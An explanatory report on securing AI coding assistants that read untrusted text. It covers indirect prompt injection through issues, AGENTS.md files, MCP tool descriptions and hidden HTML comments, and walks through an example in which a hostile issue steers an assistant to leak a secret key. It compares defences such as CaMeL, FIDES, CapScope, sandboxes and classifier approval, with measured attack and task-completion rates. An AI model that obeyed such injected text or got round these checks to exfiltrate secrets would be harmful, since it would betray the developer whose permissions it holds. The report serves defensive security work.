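# Security standards for AI coding assistants that read outside content

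## How coding assistants take in outside content, and what security assurance requires

An AI coding assistant is a language model joined to software that lets it read code, edit files, run commands and call other services. OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot are well-known examples. A developer types a request in ordinary language, and the assistant works through the project until it has a result to report. As it works, it reads a lot of text that the developer neither wrote nor checked, such as bug reports from strangers, web documentation and packages published by others. It also runs commands, often with the developer's own permissions on the machine. The security problem is that whoever writes that text may gain some control over those commands.

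Bugs in the code that assistants produce are a separate problem from hostile text in the material they read, though the two are often discussed together. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a volunteer security community, covers both, warning about outdated dependencies and deleted tests in generated code and, in other sections, about hostile text. Reviewers can catch a bug in generated code before release, but hostile text can do its damage while the assistant is still working, before there is any code to review. The two problems sometimes overlap. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, describe attacks that plant harmful calls in source files, which the developer later runs during normal work.

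### The working loop

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) separates a coding assistant into a model and a harness. The model is a trained network that takes text and returns text, and it "never acts on its own". The harness is the conventional software around the model. It assembles the model's input, carries out the actions the model requests, and enforces whatever limits exist.

Take the case of a maintainer of an open-source project who asks an assistant to fix a bug. A stranger has described the bug in a public issue, an entry in the project's online list of problems and requests. The environment in which the assistant runs commands holds a secret key, perhaps for a cloud service that the project's tests use, and the machine has network access. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out how OpenAI's product would handle such a request, and other products work in much the same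 way:

1. The harness assembles the context, meaning all the text that the model will receive. For Codex this includes general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of the sandbox and the approval rules, standing instructions from several sources, the working directory and finally the developer's request.
2. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request for some action. In the bug-fixing example an early tool call would fetch the issue.
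3. The harness runs the tool, if its permission model allows that. The permission model is the set of rules that decide which actions the assistant may take alone, which need approval and which the harness blocks.
4. The harness appends the tool's output to the context and sends the longer text back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model returns an answer with no tool call in it.

The issue, which a stranger wrote, enters the model's context at the fourth step of the first pass. It stays there while the model generates everything that follows, including the commands that search the code, run the tests and edit the files.

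The basic design of a coding assistant is very simple. Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, built a small open-source assistant to document the design, and its central loop takes 18 lines of code. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a similar loop for Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, with an extra step that condenses the context when it grows too long.

Language models keep nothing between requests, as Valente explains, so the harness has to resend the relevant history every time. In Codex, each new prompt begins with the whole previous prompt. The text of the issue therefore stays in the model's input for the rest of the session unless the harness condenses the history, and even then the summary draws on the same material. According to Bolin, a single request can also lead to hundreds of tool calls, which is a lot for a person to approve one at a time. OWASP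 observes that many developers turn on automatic approval instead.

A harness can state a limit without anything enforcing it. Valente noticed his model proposing changes to files it had never read, so he added a sentence to its standing instructions requiring it to read them first. Such an instruction makes the behaviour more likely but does not guarantee it. A sandbox, in which the operating system or a virtual machine restricts the files and networks a program can reach, enforces those limits regardless of what the model outputs. But a sandbox may cover less than a developer assumes. Codex applies its sandbox only to the shell tool it supplies, and tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

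### The channels

External content here means any text the assistant reads that its user did not write or vouch for. Combining the lists in OWASP, Liu and colleagues and *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) gives the following channels:

- Repository files, including source code, comments, READMEs, configuration and even file names. Error messages and logs belong here too, since the assistant reads them when a command fails.
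- Instruction files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the assistant reads as standing guidance for the project.
- Issues, pull requests (proposed changes to the code) and the comments that reviewers leave on them.
- Web pages, whether the developer points to them or the assistant finds them through a search.
- Package metadata: manifests, changelogs and release notes.
- Responses from servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol through which assistants connect to outside tools and data. The servers' descriptions of their own tools also enter the context, and a server can change a description after the developer has approved it. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) counts 25 classes of entry point through MCP alone.
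- Skills and plugins, which are installable packages of instructions or code. Liu and colleagues point out that publishing a skill can take no more than a text file and a week-old account.

The channels differ in who can write to them and how long the effect lasts. Anyone with an account can usually open an issue on a public project, but the issue has an effect only when an assistant reads it. To get a malicious instruction file in front of an assistant, an attacker needs a project to accept a pull request or a developer to open an unfamiliar repository that already contains the file. The file then influences every session in the project. It can also rank high in the prompt. Codex, for example, combines its standing instructions and passes them to the model under the same "user" role as the developer's request.

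### Indirect prompt injection

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for an attack in which someone places instructions in material that a model will later retrieve. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's session. The paper demonstrated the attack on systems including a chat assistant and code-completion engines, and compared processing untrusted retrieved text to executing arbitrary code. A successful attack can make a coding assistant run a command, whereas a chatbot would probably just display bad text.

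In the bug-fixing example, the issue might contain an ordinary bug report together with text that steers the assistant towards reading the secret key and sending it elsewhere. Each step resembles part of an honest repair, since assistants routinely read environment settings, run scripts and contact servers. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) makes the general point about MCP that injected instructions can redirect an assistant without breaking any surface-level access control. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes a public demonstration of a similar attack, in which an issue in a public repository led an assistant to collect information from private repositories and publish it in a pull request, a normal feature of the code-hosting site.

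Other areas of computing have largely dealt with injection attacks. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a name on a web form. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately so that the database engine never interprets the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C explains why this remedy does not work for language models. A language model receives one sequence of tokens, which are small units of text, and predicts the next. The developer's request and an issue filed by a stranger are both parts of that sequence, and nothing in the mechanism ensures that only the request is treated as a command.

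Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, turned this lack of separation into a quantity. They treat a model g as a function with two inputs, an instruction slot and a data slot. Let s be a task, d some data, and x a short extra request, the probe. The separation score is

sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

where D measures how much two distributions of output differ and E is the average over many triples of s, d and x. A model that ignores the slots gives the same output wherever the probe sits, and scores zero. To estimate the score in practice, the researchers chose probes with a telltale answer. One item asks for the sentiment of a paragraph, and inside the paragraph sits a question about what to call a group of crows. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the question when it should only have analysed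 it. The practical score takes the cases in which the telltale word appears when the probe is in the instruction slot, and counts the share in which it does not appear when the probe is in the data slot.

None of the 2024 models tested on 9,160 such items achieved high separation, and prompt wording and additional training either helped little or made the models less useful. Newer models resist crude injections much better, but *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that recent models still infer who is speaking largely from how a passage sounds, even when its label identifies another source. Labels, delimiters and written warnings therefore reduce the risk but do not create what *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls a hard security boundary. The survey also describes research into stronger separation,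 so the claim that models cannot reliably tell commands from data applies to current models. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection.

Even perfect separation in Zverev's sense would solve only part of the problem. The question about crows is unrelated to the task around it, but a bug report is supposed to influence what the assistant does. It names the fault, describes the right behaviour and often lists commands that reproduce the failure. In one case in *The Devil is in the Context*, the user asked the assistant to follow the setup instructions in a document, and those instructions contained the attack. A rule against obeying anything in external content would have blocked the user's own request. The developer needs an assistant that uses the issue as information about the bug without letting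 it influence what happens to the key.

### The confused deputy

Long before language models existed, security engineers used the term "confused deputy" for a program that misuses its authority on someone else's behalf. Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler on a commercial time-sharing system. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. The system's billing records were in the same directory. When a user gave the name of the billing file, the operating system checked the compiler's permissions and allowed the write, and the compiler overwrote the records.

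Every line of the compiler was correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own licence and the user's, with no way to indicate which it was using for a given action. He proposed using a capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. A user without rights to the billing file would have no such token to give the compiler.

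David C applies the idea to language models and calls them "inherently confusable". Redesigning the system around Hardy's compiler could in principle let it keep its authorities apart, but a model mixes every source together before it produces any output. Developers should therefore put limits outside the model and assume that an attacker can reach any tool the model can reach. David C also repeats a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level.

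In the bug-fixing example, applying the rule strictly protects the key, because the stranger has no right to it, but also blocks the repair, because the stranger has no right to change the code. Much of the design work on coding assistants is an attempt to find a more selective approach.

### Security assurance and the assurance case

An organisation that wants to depend on such an assistant needs reasons to believe specific claims about it. One definition in the *Security Assurance* entry of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary refers to "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. Several others concern confidence in a set of controls or in the enforcement of a policy. To apply any of these definitions, someone must first state what the system should prevent, and "the assistant is secure" is too vague.

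An assurance case is a structured argument that links such a claim to the evidence for it. NIST's entry for *assurance case* lists its parts as a top-level claim, systematic argumentation, underlying evidence and explicit assumptions. The standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 (ISO, 2022) also includes context and the inferences that connect one statement to the next.

For the bug-fixing example, the top-level claim could be that no text in an issue can cause the secret key to leave the developer's environment. One possible argument is that the commands the assistant runs cannot read the key. Another is that the assistant can read the key but has no way to send it to an outsider. The evidence might include the sandbox configuration and logs of attempted attacks. The assumptions would include that the operating system enforces the sandbox, that the developer leaves it switched on, and that every tool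 runs inside it. Writing these assumptions down is useful because the last one is false for a Codex user who has connected an MCP server. The second argument can also fail, because an assistant that is blocked from unknown network addresses could still leak the key through a public pull request.

The context has to name versions. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) explains that an update to the harness can change which tools are available or how the model's context is put together, even if the model stays the same. A test result from March may therefore no longer describe the product in June. This is awkward for software that vendors update often, and it counts against any scheme that examines a product only once.

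### Types of document

People use the word "standard" for documents with very different force. Buyers and regulators can usefully distinguish these documents by who writes them and whether anyone can check compliance with them.

| Type | Who writes it | Whether anyone can check compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Agencies, companies, volunteer communities | Rarely; it offers advice with no pass mark |
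| Control catalogue | Usually a government agency or standards body | Yes, for the safeguards that an organisation has selected from it |
| Verification standard | Often a security community | Yes; each requirement describes something a tester can confirm or refute |
| Protocol specification | The maintainers of the protocol | Yes for message formats, less so for duties such as asking the user's consent |
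| Formal standard | Committees of recognised bodies such as ISO or ETSI | Yes where it sets requirements; an auditor or laboratory may certify the result |
| Law | Legislatures and regulators | Yes; regulators and courts decide, sometimes after a conformity assessment |

Conformity assessment is the procedure a manufacturer or an outside body uses to show that a product meets a standard or a legal requirement. Guidance has no such procedure. OWASP, for instance, sensibly advises developers to restrict an assistant's context to the minimum the task needs, but two competent reviewers could disagree about whether a given product complies. A document is also not binding on everyone just because a government publishes it. *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (Ross, McEvilley and Winstead, 2022), a NIST publication, states that organisations outside government may use it voluntarily.

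Some documents fall between the types. The NCSC bases its product assessments on documents that set out principles and break each one into claims that a manufacturer can readily support with evidence. In those assessments, the document serves as a standard. NCSC's *Making principles based assurance a reality* presents this method of claims, argument and evidence as a way to make assurance cases repeatable.

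A document can also set requirements that are easy to check but miss the problem. For example, an MCP server can follow the protocol and still deliver hostile text in a valid message, which would pass a conformance test on the message format.

### What different evidence can show

Design analysis examines the assistant's architecture to determine which outcomes it permits. It can support very strong claims. For example, if a key is absent from every environment the assistant can reach, no wording in an issue will extract it. However, such a claim depends on its assumptions being true, and it does not establish that the shipped product matches the design.

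In controlled tests of the product itself, testers place hostile text where the assistant will read it and record what it does. One successful attack disproves a claim that such attacks are impossible. If every attack fails, the test shows only that this version resisted those particular attacks. Liu and colleagues recorded high attack success rates against two popular products, but they tested versions from mid-2025.

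Field reports, meaning vulnerability disclosures and accounts of incidents, reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, in configurations that people use. But they are poor evidence of how often problems occur, because researchers look harder at popular products, victims may never notice a theft, and a product may have no reports only because no one has examined it.

Public consultation shows what vendors, users and researchers consider feasible, and where they disagree about who should bear the cost. Agencies need that information to write requirements that people will follow, but it cannot establish whether a particular assistant would keep the key safe.

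## Design analysis: tracking where input came from

A harness can treat the stranger's issue differently from the developer's request only if it tracks where each came from. Engineers call the origin and history of data its provenance. The word covers three questions: who produced something, whether anyone has altered it since, and whether its text may direct the assistant. Software developers have mature tools for checking authorship and alteration, but those tools were not designed to determine what an assistant should obey.

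### Signatures, pins and attestations

A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved an exact sequence of bytes, and the check fails if even one character changes. Commit pinning identifies a version of a project by a hash, a fingerprint computed from the content, so a developer who asks for that version should get either the same files every time or an error. A build attestation is a signed statement of which source code and build process produced a package. The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework grades how far users can rely on such statements.

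*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* describes a similar idea for the tools that assistants connect to. The proposal, called the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, gives tool providers a cryptographic identity and makes each version of a tool's definition immutable. This would prevent impostors from passing as known providers and servers from changing a tool's description unnoticed after the developer has approved it.

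An attack can go ahead even when all these checks pass. Suppose a contributor slips a sentence into the project's AGENTS.md file telling assistants to upload their environment settings whenever a test fails. A busy maintainer accepts the pull request and signs the commit. The signature is valid, the pin matches and the attestation names the right repository, but the assistant still treats the sentence as standing guidance, and pinning preserves the hostile version. Pinning itself can also fail, as the Plugin4Shell vulnerability showed.

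The developer's own request usually has no signature, but the assistant should follow it. Whether a passage may direct the assistant depends on its role in the session, and that role can change from one task to the next. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that agents may legitimately need to follow outside documentation. The harness therefore has to decide for each task which passages may direct the assistant, using signatures as one piece of evidence.

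### Telling the model which text to distrust

The simplest approach is to mark external content inside the prompt. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes delimiting, in which the harness places special tokens before and after the untrusted text and tells the model about the boundary. A stronger version, datamarking, replaces all whitespace in the text with a special token, so a reminder appears at every word.

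*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a trial of a similar method on emails, with a marker every eight characters. The method worked mainly by disrupting how the model splits trigger phrases into tokens, which is less reassuring than if the model had been responding to the warning. It would probably also work poorly in some other languages. The trial included a check that the model could still summarise text well, but coding is more demanding because indentation has meaning in Python and an assistant that edits a file has to reproduce the surrounding lines exactly.

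Developers can also train the model to rank its sources. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces this method to a three-level scheme from 2024 that ranks the system's instructions first, the user's second and text from tools last. Its creators trained a model on invented conflicts between the levels. The 2026 work extends the scheme to five levels and adds the rule, borrowed from older security models, that a low level must never override a high one.

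Training makes a model more likely to respect the ranking but cannot enforce it. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites several evaluations that found the ranking brittle in commercial models, and according to *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), OpenAI's own automated attack system consistently got round the defences of GPT-5.5. The harness can also undermine the ranking. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes attacks in which the harness reinserts outside content at a higher instruction level, so that even a model that follows the ranking perfectly would obey the attacker. Codex creates a similar exposure by passing AGENTS.md to the model in the same role as the developer's request.

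### Keeping the planning model away from the text

The remaining designs assume that an injection will sometimes succeed, and try to limit the harm. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns. To varying degrees, they follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. The right-hand column applies each pattern to the bug-fixing example.

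| Pattern | How it works | Effect on the bug-fixing task |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | No repair is possible, because the model never sees the code |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading untrusted data | The issue cannot add a tool call but can alter what goes into one |
| Map-reduce | An isolated model reads each item and returns a restricted answer, which a later step combines | Useful for sorting a hundred issues, less so for repairing one bug |
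| Dual model | A planning model holds the tools; a quarantined model with no tools reads untrusted text | The planner can pass the issue's content around without seeing it |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | As above, with an explicit account of where each value goes |
| Context minimisation | The harness removes the user's prompt once it has served its purpose | Little help, since the danger lies in the issue |

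CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, is the best-known example of the code-then-execute pattern. For the bug-fixing example, the planning model might write the following program from the developer's request alone:

```
issue  = read_issue(42)
test   = quarantined_model("Which test fails?", issue)
result = run_test(test)
```

An interpreter, ordinary software with no language model in it, then runs the program. Nothing the stranger wrote can add a fourth line, because the planning model finished before the issue was read. The stranger can still influence the value called `test`, perhaps by getting the quarantined model to return a shell command instead of a test's name. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) makes the same point, that separating the two models stops injected tool calls but still lets injected content travel inside values that the plan uses.

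CaMeL tags each value with its source. The interpreter sets the tags, so a deceived model cannot change them. When the program reaches `run_test`, the interpreter can detect from the tag that the argument derives from an untrusted issue and apply a rule. For instance, the rule might require the argument to match the name of an existing test.

This protection depends on the interpreter tagging values correctly and on someone having written suitable rules. It also assumes that the user's request is safe. If a developer pastes the stranger's bug report into the request, the system treats the report as trusted. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that planning in advance does not protect against injections in the user's own prompt.

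CaMeL can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted attacks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, no attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 30.9% of the tasks. An undefended agent completed 61.9%, and 41.5% of the attacks on it succeeded. Hu and colleagues had cut CaMeL's retry limit from ten to three to save computing costs, and they report that the original paper's completion rate was about 35%. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* credits CaMeL with provable security on 77% of AgentDojo tasks but doesn't name the model. The completion rate probably depends a lot on the model and the set-up, so a buyer should not treat any of these percentages as a fixed property of the design.

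CaMeL is also a worse fit for coding than for office work. The program above stops before the repair because nobody can write the repair without first seeing the test result and the code. If the planning model reads them, it is no longer isolated. Hu and colleagues tested the extreme case on 232 debugging tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real issues from public projects. They gave one model the issue and another the tools, and allowed no communication from the first to the second. This setup blocked every attack but completed none of the repairs.

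### Working the example with labels

Information-flow control is a less rigid approach. The assistant keeps its usual loop, and the harness tracks what has entered the context. The method dates from the 1970s. Each piece of data has a two-part label. Integrity records how far the harness may trust the data, and confidentiality records who may see it. In the simplest version, data is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and either public (L, for low secrecy) or secret (H, for high).

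When the harness combines two pieces of data, the result takes the lower integrity and the higher secrecy of the two. Computer scientists call this operation a join and write it ⊔. For example:

(T, H) ⊔ (U, L) = (U, H)

A trusted secret combined with untrusted public text gives untrusted, secret data. Since a language model mixes everything in its context, the context as a whole takes the join of all the labels in it. Now add one rule, that the harness blocks network sends when the context is both untrusted and secret. The bug-fixing session would go as follows:

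| What enters the context | Its label | Context afterwards | Network sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's request | (T, L) | (T, L) | Allowed |
| The stranger's issue | (U, L) | (U, L) | Allowed |
| The secret key, printed by a command | (T, H) | (U, H) | Blocked |

The context ends up at (U, H) whether the assistant prints the key or opens the issue first. The wording of the issue doesn't matter either, because the harness doesn't check whether the text is malicious.

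The rule doesn't stop every attack. After the second row, a hostile issue could still cause the assistant to download a harmful package or post a misleading comment in the developer's name, since no secret is involved. The rule also blocks legitimate work, because the project's tests use the key to reach a cloud service and can no longer do so by the third row.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called FIDES, which has more precise labels and two separate rules. The first rule allows a tool call with consequences only if the decision to make it and all its arguments come from trusted data. The second allows a call that sends information only if every recipient has permission to read it. To support the second rule, the secrecy part of a label can list the permitted readers. When two pieces of data are combined, only the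 readers on both lists may read the result.

Suppose the key's label lists the developer and the cloud service as its permitted readers. The issue is public, so combining it with the key leaves those two readers unchanged. The secrecy rule would let the tests send the key to the cloud service, but would block sending it to an unknown server or including it in a public pull request. FIDES's integrity rule is harder to satisfy, because running the tests is a consequential action and the assistant has already read the issue.

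### How quickly everything becomes untrusted

A coding assistant reads files from the start of a session, and strangers may have contributed to many of them. In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) classify everything that comes from the working repository or from command output as untrusted, including AGENTS.md and skill files. This is reasonable, but under the simple labels the context becomes untrusted as soon as the assistant opens one file, and it stays untrusted for the rest of the session. A summary of the history is also labeled untrusted. With FIDES's integrity rule in force, the assistant could not then make the edit that the developer asked for.

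*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the general problem label explosion, where every piece of data ends up with every label and tracking them achieves nothing. The shell makes this worse because FIDES labels a tool's result with the join of everything the tool may have read. A calendar tool can read only a few things, but a command that runs a test suite can read most of the machine, including the key. A cautious harness would have to mark the command's output untrusted and secret even if it shows only that one test failed.

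Costa and colleagues used AgentDojo and GPT-4o to measure how adding labels and rules to a plain agent affects task completion. The completion rate fell from 98.8% to 37.5% on the banking tasks and from 93.3% to 20% on the messaging tasks. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is also a normal request for a coding assistant.

FIDES reduces the damage by hiding data from the model. When a tool returns something that would lower the context's standing, the harness stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool or ask a quarantined model a question about it. With the rules on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the plain agent under the same rules. However, it completed only 50% of tasks, averaged equally across the four environments, compared with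 84% for the plain agent without rules. The gap was smaller with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model.

Costa and colleagues recorded 152 genuine attack successes against the plain agent and 21 against FIDES when neither had rules, and none against either with rules. Hiding data in variables therefore stopped most of the attacks even without rules. The researchers labelled a data field untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. This gave them an advantage over a company labelling its own repositories, which would not know in advance which fields attackers will use.

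### Letting some information through

One remedy is to pass on only values of a restricted type. In FIDES, a quarantined model can read the issue and return a yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list. The harness adds the type to the label, so a rule can accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer, which is too short to contain an instruction, but refuse untrusted free text.

A hostile issue can still make the quarantined model give a false answer, such as the wrong file from a list, and each additional question the planner asks gives the attacker another answer to influence. Costa and colleagues say only that a yes-or-no value is unlikely on its own to lead to an injection, and they left this feature out of the version they tested because few AgentDojo tasks needed it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose something similar for coding, in which a quarantined model turns outside documentation into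 a strictly formatted description of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. The assistant then doesn't see the explanations and worked examples, which are often the reason to open the documentation. Even more would be lost from a bug report, because the description of what the program should do rarely fits a fixed form.

Hu and colleagues relaxed the format of messages between agents but limited their length. In their design, one agent reads the issue and sends hints of at most 100 characters to a second agent, which edits the code and never sees the issue. A detector screens each hint for injected instructions. With GPT-5.2 as the model, this design solved 62.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 61.2% for an ordinary agent. The planted instructions succeeded in 97% of runs against the ordinary agent and in none against the two-agent design.

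The researchers then designed an attack to get past their own defence. They used an automated search to find hints that would fool the second agent, and instructed the first agent to copy them out, which it always did. The attack succeeded in 11 of 232 cases, or 4.7%. It never worked again when they reran those 11 cases five times each, which suggests that success depends on chance. Occasional success may still be enough for an attacker with many targets. Hu and colleagues claim no formal guarantee, and their design roughly doubled the cost per task. The design also treats only the issue as untrusted. Both agents see the repository and command output, so a malicious comment in a source file would reach the second agent directly.

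A person can also endorse content by reading it and then raising its label from untrusted to trusted. This might work well for a short issue if the person sees all the text the model receives. One example in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* hides its instructions in an HTML comment, which the issue page would not display. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn about tired reviewers and about attacks that never trigger a request for approval. For example, an assistant might add a reference to a malicious package, which the developer then installs when the build fails. Costa and colleagues mention using an automatic detector to raise labels instead. The protection is then no stronger than the detector, and they caution that this can dilute the guarantee.

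CapScope, a system by Bouras and colleagues, avoids raising labels by fixing the assistant's authority before the context becomes untrusted. Given only the developer's request and the names of the project's files, a model predicts which files and commands the task will need. Conventional code checks the prediction and freezes it. The lead agent then delegates parts of the job to helper agents, each with a subset of those permissions, so that the helper running the tests cannot edit the source.

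The tests of CapScope used five small Python repairs, with hostile text in a README, an AGENTS.md file, a skill, a source comment or the test output. The attack took effect in 3 of 75 runs with CapScope, all through AGENTS.md, compared with 33 of 75 under a single policy tailored to the task and 47 of 75 with no policy. The agent completed 68 repairs with CapScope and 72 with no policy. The average run took more than twice as long with CapScope, partly because the model kept retrying actions that the harness had refused.

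This is the most encouraging result for coding so far, though it comes from one inexpensive model and very small projects. CapScope is not designed to keep secrets. If an agent has permission to read the key and to write somewhere outsiders can see, the design does not prevent it from copying the key there. A design for the bug-fixing example would need both CapScope's limits on actions and some form of secrecy label.

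### What a proof covers

Researchers prove theorems about a mathematical model of an agent, and Costa and colleagues state precisely what theirs says. The property is called explicit secrecy. Let g be the combined effect on stored data of the tool calls in a particular run, and let d₁ and d₂ be two possible starting states that look the same to an outsider. Explicit secrecy requires that

g(d₁) and g(d₂) also look the same to the outsider.

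In the bug-fixing example, d₁ and d₂ could be identical except for the key's value. If the outsider sees the same thing after the same sequence of calls runs on each, the calls did not copy the key anywhere public.

The condition "same sequence of calls" leaves out leaks through the choice of calls. An assistant could request one web page if the key begins with a letter and a different page if it begins with a digit. Neither request contains any part of the key, but whoever runs the website learns something about it and could learn the rest through repetition. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that their property does not cover such leaks, because preventing them would block most useful work. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) objects that the property is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, and that leaks through control can be made efficient. Its own theorem covers influence through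 control and allows for the randomness of language models, whereas the FIDES proof treats the model as deterministic. However, the theorem's guarantee is stated in probabilities and does not cover what an observer learns from whether the program finishes.

A proof also depends on the people who build and configure the product to make sure that the labels are right, that every tool call goes through the check and that the list of what each tool can read is complete. The FIDES analysis assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, which is false for an assistant connected to a malicious MCP server. Bouras and colleagues likewise assume that every action is fully checked, and they acknowledge that an allowed test command can run hostile project code without any further tool call. An assurance case should list each of these conditions as an assumption and give evidence for it.

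### What a provenance record could contain

A standard need not choose between CaMeL, FIDES and CapScope, and at this stage it probably shouldn't, given how little testing any of them has had on real coding work. It could instead require the harness to keep a record that all of these designs would need in some form. For each piece of text that enters the context, the record could include:

- the channel it came through, the exact version or hash, and the result of any signature check
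- who could have written it, which for a repository file may mean every contributor whose changes the maintainers accepted
- its integrity label and its permitted readers, with the rule that assigned them
- the role in which the harness passed it to the model, so that a reviewer can spot outside text with the rank of a user's request
- the inputs behind it, if it is a summary, a model's answer or a file that the assistant wrote
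- any endorsement, with the name of the person or detector responsible and the exact text approved

Tracking which inputs influenced a file matters most when later sessions will read it. An assistant that reads a hostile issue and then writes notes into AGENTS.md can turn a stranger's text into instructions that its sessions follow for the next week. If the harness records only that the assistant wrote the file, there is no record that the stranger's text influenced it.

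For each consequential tool call, the record should also show where each argument came from. *SPA* (2026) describes policies that can require a particular argument to come from a trusted source. These policies are more practical than a label on the whole session. A harness could require the destination of a network request to come from the developer while letting the wording of a commit message draw on the issue.

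Testers could check such a record without access to the model's internals. They could place a unique phrase in each channel, then have the assistant summarise its history, hand work to a second agent and write a file. After each step, they would check whether each phrase still has its original label. The record would need protection because it may contain secrets, and the assistant should not be able to edit it.

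## Design analysis: limiting what the assistant may do

Even a harness that tracks provenance perfectly needs a permission model, which sets what the assistant may do after reading untrusted text. In the bug-fixing example, the permission model determines whether a malicious issue can get the assistant to access the secret key, the network or files outside the project.

### Instructions and enforced limits

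Suppose the key is in a file called `.env` and the developer wants to stop the assistant from reading it. The developer could write "never read .env" in the project's instruction file. Like the sentence Valente added to his assistant's instructions, this makes the assistant more likely to comply but doesn't guarantee it. The developer could also add a deny rule to the harness. Anthropic states in its documentation that Claude Code itself, rather than the model, enforces such rules, so no wording in a prompt changes what they allow.

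A deny rule still leaves a gap, because the harness checks the command that the model requests but not everything the command does once it is running. For example, the project's test suite can open `.env` itself, even though the harness receives only a request to run the tests. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, which the company's AI Red Team published in January 2026, explains that the harness cannot observe or control what a program does after control passes to it. Attackers often exploit this by using a permitted tool to reach a restricted one.

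The operating system can enforce limits on the programs the assistant runs. A program can open a file or a network connection only through the system's kernel, and in a sandbox the kernel blocks any request outside the limits. The limits apply to the test suite, the scripts it starts and anything those scripts download.

Kernels have faults too, but attackers have tested them for much longer than they have tested coding assistants. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that standard isolation software held up in all the company's products, and that the failures were in the parts Anthropic had built around it.

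### The layers of a permission model

| Layer | What it enforces | Where it sits | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command allowlist | Which commands run without a question | The harness | A command's text shows what it will do |
| Approval prompt | A person's decision on one action | The harness | The person reads and understands the request |
| Classifier approval | A second model's decision on one action | The harness or the maker's server | The classifier recognises danger and knows what the user authorised |
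| File limits | Which files programs can read or change | The operating system, or only the harness | Nothing in the writable folders later runs with wider rights |
| Egress limits | Which network addresses programs can contact | A proxy or firewall outside the sandbox | Approved addresses cannot pass data to an attacker |
| Sandbox or virtual machine | File and network limits for every program inside | The kernel, or the software that runs the virtual machine | Everything risky runs inside, and the boundary has no exploitable fault |
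| Short-lived credentials | What the assistant can do on other services, and for how long | The service, or a proxy that holds the real credential | The remaining rights are too narrow to do much harm |

Allowlists save time, but a command's text doesn't reliably show what it will do. A rule that allows every command starting with `python` allows any Python code to run. Even `npm test` runs the project's test script, which a hostile pull request can change. The matching can also fail. A flaw in Cursor's allowlist let some commands run without the required approval. NVIDIA considers command lists redundant where operating-system limits are in place, but useful as a backup if the sandbox is misconfigured.

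Classifier approval uses a second model to decide whether an action may proceed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that sees the user's messages and the requested tool calls, but not the web pages and files that the assistant has read. Text in a hostile issue therefore cannot reach the classifier directly. The classifier also doesn't see the assistant's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. It checks whether the user authorised the specific action. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" does not authorise deleting branches from a shared server.

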